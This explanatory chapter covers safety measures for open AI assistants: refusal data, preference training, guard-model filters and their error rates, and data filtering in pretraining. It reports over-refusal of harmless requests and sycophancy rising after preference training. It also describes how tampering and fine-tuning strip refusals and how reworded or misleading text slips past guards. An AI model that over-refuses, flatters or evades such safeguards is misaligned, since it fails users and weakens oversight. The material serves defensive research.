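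The rule fitted the project's approach to safety, which Kilcher and colleagues compare to informed consent. They wanted the assistant to tell people about dangers and its own unreliability rather than refuse whole categories of questions. Volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to warn users who asked about medicine, law or chemistry, and to decline only illegal or highly inappropriate requests. The rule probably also spared volunteers some unpleasant reading and kept harmful answers out of a public dataset.

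So the data should contain many careful answers to risky questions and few refusals of plainly harmful ones. The number of refusals is unknown, because the paper doesn't count them and some volunteers must have broken the rule. Kilcher and colleagues report that the trained models followed the guidelines consistently, but they give no refusal rate on harmful requests. A reward model trained on these rankings would have had few examples to learn from when it scored a refusal to help with fraud. The rankers' instruction to put helpfulness first might even have favored the compliant reply.

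In the Brazilian project *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a small Portuguese model on 291,223 examples, including OpenAssistant's. The model then gave safe replies to only about 1–3% of harmful requests. After further training on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general material, it replied safely to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests that were not in the training data. OpenAssistant was one of many sources, so the first result can't be attributed to its data in particular. It does show that training on many ordinary helpful conversations doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse.

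The proportions mattered as much as the number of refusals. An earlier mixture had the same refusals but only about 11% general material, and its model refused half of the harmless requests in a small test. The final version, with about 48% general material, refused 9.2% of a larger set. The final model is otherwise weak, scoring near chance on Brazilian school and law exams, so the same mixture may not suit a stronger model.

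### Toxicity and the people who ranked

The paper's main check on harmful content compared moderation decisions with scores from Detoxify, a program that rates text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar faults. Messages that reviewers or moderators removed scored 4.6% for toxicity on average, against 1.0% for messages they kept. The removed messages also scored higher for threats, insults, obscenity, sexual content and attacks on people's identity. Kilcher and colleagues take this as evidence that moderation worked, but point out that even the removed messages had low scores, so a program like this could not have replaced the moderators.

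Low toxicity is weak evidence that the data wouldn't help someone do harm. Detoxify detects abusive language, and a polite, well-written scam message contains none. The comparison also covers only five languages, though these account for over 83% of the messages.

In a survey of 270 annotators, about 2% of all contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The survey was announced in the project's chat group, so the most active members were probably the most likely to respond. A small number of very active volunteers also contributed a large share of the data, and the paper warns that the data may therefore overrepresent their values and interests.

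Merging several rankings prevents one careless or malicious person from deciding the result, but it can't correct a blind spot that most rankers share. A group of young men, for example, might underestimate the danger of a reply that would help someone track a former partner's phone. The paper doesn't test whether anything like this happened.

Paid crowdworkers can introduce bias as well. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the part of Anthropic's data where people tried to provoke harmful replies than in the part about helpfulness. Models they trained on the full data wrongly refused harmless requests, more often for some demographic groups than for others. One explanation is that the models learned to associate those groups' names with requests they should refuse.

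Kilcher and colleagues warned that unsafe content might still have slipped through and that the models might behave unsafely. The models were also likely to be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model is hijacked by instructions in the text it reads. The researchers recommended using the models only for academic research, but this was not a condition of use because the project had released its code and data under a permissive license.

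### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Newer open datasets tend to handle the two qualities separately. One approach is to leave out harmful material and collect better judgments about the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) places OpenAssistant in a first generation of preference data with simple prompts and limited quality control. The paper's own dataset, from Nvidia, has 40,476 pairs of replies. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged them. Those who worked on science or programming needed a relevant degree or job experience.

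Three to five people compared each pair of replies and said how much better one was, or that neither was valid. Nvidia dropped a pair if anyone rejected both replies, which avoids forced choices between two bad ones. It then kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even these were too far apart. This selection partly explains the annotators' high measured agreement. Nvidia also removed potentially unsafe prompts and replies, so a reward model trained on this dataset alone learns little about when to refuse.

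PKU-SafeRLHF instead rates every reply on both helpfulness and harmlessness. *CleanRM* (2026) describes it as a set of more than 30,000 dialogues with separate annotations for each, plus labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A developer can use the severity labels to see that both replies in a pair are harmful, which a ranking alone would not show.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the institute Ai2 on its fully open models, shows how far training recipes have moved from OpenAssistant's. To fine-tune the small version of its reasoning model, Ai2 used 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts, 0.3% of the total, and replaced the volunteers' replies with new ones written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Another 89,642 prompts, about 4%, came from three safety datasets.

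Ai2 also used no human rankings for that model's preference stage. For each of 200,000 prompts, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred reply and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected reply, on the assumption that the larger model's reply was better. This method is cheap and improved the model's reasoning, as intended. The assumption is less reliable for the 11,881 safety prompts in the set, because if both models comply with a harmful request, the more competent harmful answer becomes the preferred one unless someone filters it out.

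Other projects make sure that the replies being ranked include a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers safety training in many languages, samples three replies to each harmful prompt and also instructs the model to write a refusal. If the sampled replies include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, that refusal becomes the preferred reply. The training data also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since the model might otherwise learn to refuse any short request for a task.

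*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals the model wrote when instructed to. Training toward the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned, apparently because their wording was so unlike its own. Training toward the model's own refusals did not have these effects. This is consistent with OpenAssistant's suspicion that rankings work better on text from the model itself.

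### What preference training changes

Many open projects now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as before, but the score of a reply is now β log(p_new / p_old). Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the assistant gives the whole reply before and after this training, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss is low when the preferred reply has gained probability relative to the rejected one.

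That can happen without any visible change in behavior. Menezes and colleagues report three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In one, on an earlier version of their model, the preferred refusals ended up about one point ahead of the compliant replies, and the training program ranked almost every pair correctly. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

A model can score well in training and still be more likely to comply than to refuse. With β set to 0.1, a one-point lead for the refusal means that training made it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the compliant reply. If the compliant reply had started out a billion times more likely than the refusal, it would still be about 45,000 times more likely after training. Developers therefore have to check the replies a model generates on its own.

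Preference training can undo some of the safety gained in earlier steps. Ai2 publishes its models at every stage, so Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) could test each stage in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave the 7-billion-weight models 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had a Claude model judge the answers. The Instruct model answers directly, while the Think model reasons at length first. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

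| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning on examples accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers. DPO then raised the unsafe share for both models. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but only the Think model ended below its level after fine-tuning, and only on that test. The Instruct model's change on SORRY-Bench amounts to about four answers and could be chance, but on AILuminate its unsafe answers rose from about 58 to about 118. On Ai2's own safety tests, the Think model of this size instead became safer, with its score rising from 65.8 to 67.7 with DPO and to 70.7 by the end.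 The two groups used different tests, so both results may be right. Neither suggests that DPO made the model much safer.

Pairs that aren't about safety can also have such effects. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that DPO on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with GPT-4 as the judge, weakened refusals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO pairs included 125,000 from the strong-and-weak-model method, and others made by having GPT-4.1 judge replies from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone.

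## Filtering conversations, requests and replies

A reward model ranks replies, but no particular score means a reply is safe. To keep harmful text out, a project needs a filter, which judges each item separately and passes or flags it. An open project can put filters at three points.

| What the filter checks | What goes in | What comes out | What can happen to a flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|
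| Training conversations | A message and the conversation before it | Labels or scores | Deletion, rewriting, or review by a moderator |
| Requests | The user's message, before the assistant answers | A verdict, often with a category of harm | A refusal, or referral to a person |
| Replies | The request and the assistant's draft reply | A verdict, often with a category of harm | A refusal in place of the draft, a new draft, or referral to a person |

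A request filter will probably stop a fraudster who asks a hosted assistant for a hundred fake bank texts. If the fraudster calls them customer reminders, the request looks ordinary, and only a reply filter can catch a text that asks for a login code. Checking replies can also avoid needless alarms, because a harmful request does no damage if the assistant refuses it.

### The labels on OpenAssistant's messages

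OpenAssistant relied on volunteers to filter its training conversations. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each message was spam, was in the wrong language, or contained personal data, hate speech or sexual content. Personal data meant information that could identify a private person and wasn't already public. Hate speech meant prejudice against a group protected by law in Germany, Britain, the United States or the volunteer's own country. Volunteers also rated messages on scales from violent to harmless and from rude to polite. The second scale is labelled "toxicity" in the published files.

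The website removed a message automatically once several volunteers had marked it as spam. Messages with the other warning labels went to human moderators, who could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Deleting a message also removed all the replies beneath it, including good ones. Users far outnumbered moderators, so Kilcher and colleagues gave the moderators a "Trollboard", a ranking of users by the reports, down-votes and negative labels they had received.

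None of these labels records whether a message would help someone commit a crime. The rules banned illegal text, so a careful volunteer could have reported a scam message or given it a low quality score. But a harmless but bad answer could have received the same score, so a developer could not later have used the labels to find the dangerous messages.

The project also compared the volunteers' labels with scores from Detoxify, the automatic toxicity program, on 115,153 messages. Each kind of label correlated with at least one of the scores, which suggests that the program could help moderators decide what to read first. But it could not have replaced them, as the scores for sexually explicit content show. Those scores averaged 1.39% for 3,422 removed messages and 0.177% for 71,359 retained ones. If those scores were accurate probabilities, about 48 of the removed messages and 126 of the retained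 ones would be explicit, so most of the explicit messages would have passed human moderation. Some of the program's other scores were odd. The request to explain monopsony to a dog scored 3.6% for toxicity, about 80 times as much as the question that opened the conversation.

A project can also keep the request in a flagged conversation and replace the reply. This keeps an example of how to handle the request, which would be lost if the conversation were deleted. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite 1,000 harmful replies into safe ones of similar length, tone and detail, although they used the results to test guard models rather than to train an assistant.

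### An early open guard model

Unlike training data, which people can label at their own pace, a live assistant's conversations must be checked within moments. In March 2023, *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) announced OIG-moderation, a small dataset for training a guard model that anyone could use. LAION, the nonprofit behind OpenAssistant, published it with the company Ontocord and others. The labels included hate, sexual content and "needs intervention".

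Some examples were conversations in which people had tried to provoke Anthropic's models, and others were toxic online comments turned into instructions. Volunteers contributed sexual prompts. The project generated artificial messages imitating depressed users, starting from a list of words associated with depression. This method probably covers only the more obvious cases, since a person in distress may use none of the words on the list.

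Nguyen and colleagues wanted the guard model to supply labels and each chatbot's operator to decide how to act on them. One operator might permit sexual content but block attempts to extract personal data, and another might let parents choose. The company Together trained a guard with six billion weights on the first version of the data, and LAION volunteers trained several others. The announcement gave no error rates and described the models as still in development.

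### Fixed categories and written policies

Most current guard models are language models fine-tuned to give verdicts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a request filter with a fixed list of labels, each combining a verdict with a category of harm. Given a request x, the model computes a probability p(ℓ | x) for every label ℓ and chooses the most probable label. A system that only needs to pass or block the request can use the verdict and ignore the category.

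The developer chooses the categories before training. Meta derived Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories from its own usage policy, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on context. Deployers can choose a strict mode, which treats these cases as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets them through. The average score in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Deployers have to choose a mode without knowing which messages will arrive, so the average somewhat overstates the performance they can expect.

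Changing a guard model's categories usually means collecting thousands of new examples and retraining it, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the deployer instead writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model interprets it each time it checks a message. In Mozilla.ai's software for running *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model receives the policy followed by the text, reasons about them, and ends its output with one word, VIOLATION or SAFE.

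A bank could write a policy that blocks texts pretending to be from a bank but allows marked examples for staff training, and revise it the same afternoon. The deployer is also responsible for writing the policy well. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that the model comes with no default policy, so the paper's evaluation had to supply one. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

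Reasoning about a policy for every message takes time and computing power. TechInformed reports that OpenAI describes this in its technical report as a limit on always-on use, and acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

### Counting the errors

A deployer can learn most of what they need to know about a filter from its recall, false-positive rate and precision. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

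Suppose an assistant receives a million messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

Recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%, which sounds good. But precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%, so more than two flags in three are mistakes. The filter makes few errors per harmless message, but there are 199 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones. If b is the share of messages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

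precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

At the same recall, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 0.05% for 90% of them.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain a far larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. Many report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The invented filter would have an F1 of 94% on a test where half the items are harmful, but its F1 on the million messages is 46%, even though its error rates are the same.

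The multilingual reply filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was tested on 29,053 replies, of which 16.6% were unsafe, and made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses. Its recall was therefore about 93%, its false-positive rate about 6% and its precision about 75%. If only 0.5% of replies were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7%. The filter might do better than that in use, because harmless replies in a safety benchmark are probably harder to judge than everyday ones. However, its developers generated some of its training data from its failures on this benchmark, which makes the test results less impressive.

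A deployer can have people review flagged messages instead of blocking them. At one minute each, the 14,450 flags in the invented case would take one person about 240 hours, or six working weeks. Adding a second filter is cheaper than human review. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the messages flagged by both would include 4,050 harmful ones and only about 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 98%, but the filters would miss another 450 harmful messages.

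Real guards are not independent, because many are trained on similar data and definitions. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between three guards on sentences from the web, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge scored 0.60, while Llama Guard scored 0.30 to 0.34 with each of them. Some of this agreement is on correct verdicts, so the figures are only weak evidence of shared mistakes, but they suggest choosing a second guard with different categories from the first.

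### Test results and other languages

Most comparisons of guard models come from researchers who have built their own guard. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven existing guards and their own BabelGuard in 13 language settings. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and had models write requests that broke or respected each rule. They then reworded the harmful requests to look like professional or bureaucratic inquiries. The table gives recall first and the false-positive rate second.

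| Guard model | Plain requests | Reworded requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30%, 4% | 16%, 1% | 3%, 13% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67%, 22% | 21%, 2% | 24%, 17% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44%, 6% | 4%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94%, 27% | 72%, 0% | 44%, 0% |
| BabelGuard (7B) | 99%, 6% | 97%, 19% | 49%, 0% |

The last two guards received the relevant rule with each item, while the others had only their built-in categories. BabelGuard was also trained on data made in the same way as the test. The table is therefore good evidence that a guard does better when it is given the rule, but weaker evidence about which model is best. On six older benchmarks, gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 was 0.71, close to Qwen3Guard's 0.69 and below PolyGuard's 0.77. The labels in the new test are also imperfect, since five language models voted on them and human annotators agreed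 with 81.6% of a sample.

Even with the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than half of the harmful replies, which were designed to be borderline and had no openly malicious wording. When the researchers added text meant to mislead the guards, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 43% of harmful requests, and most of the other guards caught fewer than 20%.

*Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip design, compares guard models on 72,229 items in six languages. The strongest was the Qwen3Guard model with four billion parameters. The report's own guard, which is the same size, scored within one F1 point of it and had less than half its false alarm rate on one measure. Llama Guard 4, though three times as large, trailed the report's guard by 13 to 15 points in English and by more in the other languages.

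A filter that scores well on public tests may also do worse on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of public benchmark prompts, but only 34% of 145 prompts written for the study.

A filter's average score can hide poor performance in a particular language. The HaloGuard reply filter missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Results for African languages are worse. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guards in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa and isiZulu. They had a model write English prompts about local situations, translated them by machine and paid native speakers to correct and label them. Nearly half the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, because about half the prompts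 were harmful.

Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts in these languages, while other guards tended to flag harmless ones. A general assistant with nine billion weights, adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million weights that could compete with much larger models, so a shortage of suitable training data probably explains much of the failure.

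They also found that assistants often failed to help with harmful requests in these languages only because their replies were garbled or irrelevant. A test that counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make such a model look safer than it is. This accidental protection should disappear as models get better at the languages, which makes the guards' weakness more important.

### Whom false alarms fall on

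Over-refusal means turning away harmless requests. Refusal training and guard models can both cause it, often for requests that merely resemble harmful ones, such as a question from someone who wants to recognize a scam. Developers can test for it with pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Zhao and colleagues made many of their harmless requests by changing a harmful one as little as possible, and gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27% of those. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes testing the company's Inkling models on harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Over-refusal rates in such tests are much higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary traffic, where most messages do not resemble harmful requests.

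False alarms also affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem was in the human labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes later work which found that reward models were also less accurate on text in this dialect, by 4% on average. The tweet classifiers were much simpler than today's guards, so the size of the effect may have changed.

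An overall error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose speakers of one dialect send 10% of the harmless messages among the million, and the filter wrongly flags their messages twice as often as everyone else's. Their messages would account for about 1,800 of the 9,950 false alarms, or 18%, while the overall false-positive rate stayed at 1%.

Guards may also flag a text for its subject rather than for anything harmful in it. Stranisci and colleagues gave three guards sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender (non-transgender) people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. All these sentences had already triggered at least one filter of the kind developers use on pretraining text, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversation. Some of the gap may also come from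 correct flags, since web text about transgender people includes pornography.

The researchers had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were mistakes, but the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to keep a document, not whether an assistant should write it.

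### Keeping harmful examples for research

A project that deletes every harmful conversation loses the material it needs to build and test its next filter, even if those conversations are unsuitable for training an assistant. One source for OIG-moderation was Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people provoked its models. LAION's volunteers used the same collection for a dataset that trains assistants, but kept only exchanges with a harm rating of 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 4.

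OpenAssistant kept deleted messages in its records, marked as deleted, but left them out of the training files. It published the messages it had filtered out as spam separately. Nguyen and colleagues argue for more openness because, they say, keeping safety data private slows down everyone who works on the problem. Their argument is strong for insults and crude scams, which are easy to find anyway, but much weaker for correct answers about weapons, which someone could use directly. A project can store those answers separately and share them only with researchers it has vetted.

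Filters on existing assistants can also hinder this research. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 to write their scenarios partly because safety mechanisms sometimes stopped other models from producing sensitive material. When the researchers looked for a model to grade the answers, some candidates blocked the harmful prompts they were supposed to assess.

### Whom the filters protect

Request and reply filters can't stop someone who switches them off, but Tse and colleagues agree with the UK AI Security Institute that the filters are still useful alongside an open model.

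Filters mainly benefit deployers who want them to work and the people who use their services. A clinic with a booking assistant could run a guard that refers any mention of suicide to a nurse. Because the guard's weights are open too, the clinic could run it on its own machines and keep patients' messages there. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. A fraudster who uses a company's customer-service bot also faces its filters, whether or not the assistant behind the bot has open weights.

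Only the filtering of training conversations is certain to affect a private copy of an assistant, because the copy's weights already reflect what the assistant learned from those conversations.

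## Why safeguards are lost after release, and which last longer

A downloaded assistant keeps the protections that its developer built into the weights, including its training to refuse harmful requests and any gaps in its knowledge left by filtering the pretraining text. Further training can undo both, but refusals are lost much faster. They often disappear within a few dozen training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. Models that never saw the dangerous material during pretraining have resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps.

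### A change in behavior more than in knowledge

Teaching a model to refuse takes only small changes to its weights, which leave most of what it learned in pretraining intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the usual effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little training on a related task then brings those abilities back. EleutherAI's blog post about the same work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, similarly describes refusal training as suppressing knowledge.

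An assistant that declines to write fake bank messages still contains the information needed to write them, such as how banks address their customers and what a login code is for. It needs the same information to write a genuine fraud warning. Someone who undoes the refusal therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything about fraud, only get it to treat the request like any other.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested how well 21 open-weight models withstand such changes. The researchers subjected the models to nine kinds of tampering, then made harmful requests and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model had a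 worst-case score above 0.74, and those with seven or eight billion weights and no special defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90.

When the researchers dropped the condition about general ability, one Qwen model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal.

The University of Waterloo's press release on the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls the 21 models "leading", but they had at most eight billion weights, far fewer than the large Kimi and GLM models. Preliminary tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. Some of the 21 had only been pretrained, so they had no refusal training to lose, and one Mistral assistant already scored 0.64 before tampering. The study is strong evidence that small open models end up compliant after tampering, but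 it doesn't show that all of them started out safe.

Safety can also weaken when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of ordinary instructions. They then tested the models with 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Both models complied more often than before, though the increase was smaller than after deliberately harmful training. The researchers suggest that a model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

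Hossain and colleagues saw the same effect in 2026, with little loss of general ability. The clinic with the booking assistant would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

### Published copies without refusals

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one that someone else has made. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models with deliberately weakened safety behavior published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary home computers, an average of 2.4 for each original. Models with three to eight billion weights, a size that suits laptops, made up 41% of the entries.

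The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month until the autumn of 2025 to about 338 a month over the following four and a half months, an increase 10a Labs attributes mainly to automation. At least 1,055 accounts had produced such models, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Chinese models were the base for 1% of the new repositories in early 2024 and for between 43% and 55% from the second quarter of 2025 on, probably because they have become a popular starting point for derivatives of all kinds.

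The totals are approximate. A language model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments. The totals count repositories, so the same weights can appear several times, but they leave out private collections and other hosting sites. 10a Labs mentions earlier studies that found 8,608 and about 11,000 such models by other methods. In the first study, the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so models advertised as having no limits don't always comply.

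The survey also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as plainly malicious, such as tools for hacking or fraud. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The count shows what developers built and how they described it, but not whether anyone used it to commit a crime.

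### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal how to do something the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this idea on biology by training several models from scratch that differed only in what was removed from their training text.

They screened the pretraining documents in two stages. The first was a search for distinctive terms that a language model had picked out from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. This search took very little computation and cleared any document with fewer than two of the terms, about 91.6% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checked whether each remaining document was about the dangerous subjects or only used some of the same words. Running the classifier took an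 estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase that used more instructional and specialist text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Both versions also removed a lot of harmless biology text, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

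The researchers measured the result with WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Its biology questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model judged each answer separately without comparing them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.

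Filtering did not seem to harm the models' other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on 53 non-biology subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading. They acknowledge that standard tests could miss gaps, since the filters removed so much text.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text on the withheld subjects, over as many as 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. Safeguards the researchers had added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Training on harmless encyclopedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of chosen subjects.

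The researchers tried to improve on filtering by having Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information and adding the results to the training text. They hoped the models would learn errors in place of the filtered material. This gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

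### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that never learned the material can still use it when someone puts it into the conversation. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did well when it received the relevant abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text.

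How serious this is depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. But a beginner may struggle to apply a paper, and an assistant that explains it and answers follow-up questions may add more. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for information in their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model might be worse at finding the paper. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

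This limitation can also be useful, because a vaccine researcher with a filtered model could supply the papers it lacks and work with them normally. The company behind a closed model could give only vetted customers access to a database of sensitive material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes something similar, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Someone who publishes weights can't separate users this way, because they all get the same files.

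### Why filtering works for some harms and not others

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's pretraining data appeared to have little effect on the model's biology ability. The company removed some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After training both to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, and concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

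The comparison is mostly about halving the data, which is a much weaker measure than removing it. Suppose 1,000 documents explain a certain technique and a model needs to read about 20 of them to learn it. Cutting the data in half leaves 500, which is more than enough, while a filter that catches 99% leaves 10, which is too few. The two models also differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models with the same design and the same amount of training. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that a modest reduction doesn't help much, but it is little evidence about thorough filtering.

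If a training collection is thirty times as big and contains thirty times as many documents on the technique, a filter that removes 99% of them leaves 300 instead of 10. This points to a problem for large developers, because leading models train on many trillions of tokens, compared with 550 billion in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which also learn more from each document, need ever stricter filtering.

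A study of models that work with proteins instead of words is more encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving those proteins but not at other tasks. The effect was greater in larger models, up to three billion weights. Assistants may not show the same pattern, because viral proteins are probably much easier to identify in a database than dangerous passages are in web text.

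The effect of filtering training text depends at least as much on the type of harm as on the amount of text removed. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered models. They ran further tests on models from one of the studies and found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to later training.

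They distinguish knowledge from propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Specialist knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a model trained without that part can't work it out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no specialist knowledge. A model can learn to insult people from ordinary arguments, and it learns to comply from every example of a helpful answer. It may also need to have seen some harmful text to recognize what it should refuse. This account is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also conclude that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text.

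By this reasoning, filtering the training data could keep a model from learning the details of growing a dangerous virus but would do almost nothing about scam messages. Writing the fraudster's hundred bank texts requires only good English and some idea of how banks write. A developer would have to remove most business correspondence from the data to make a model bad at writing them.

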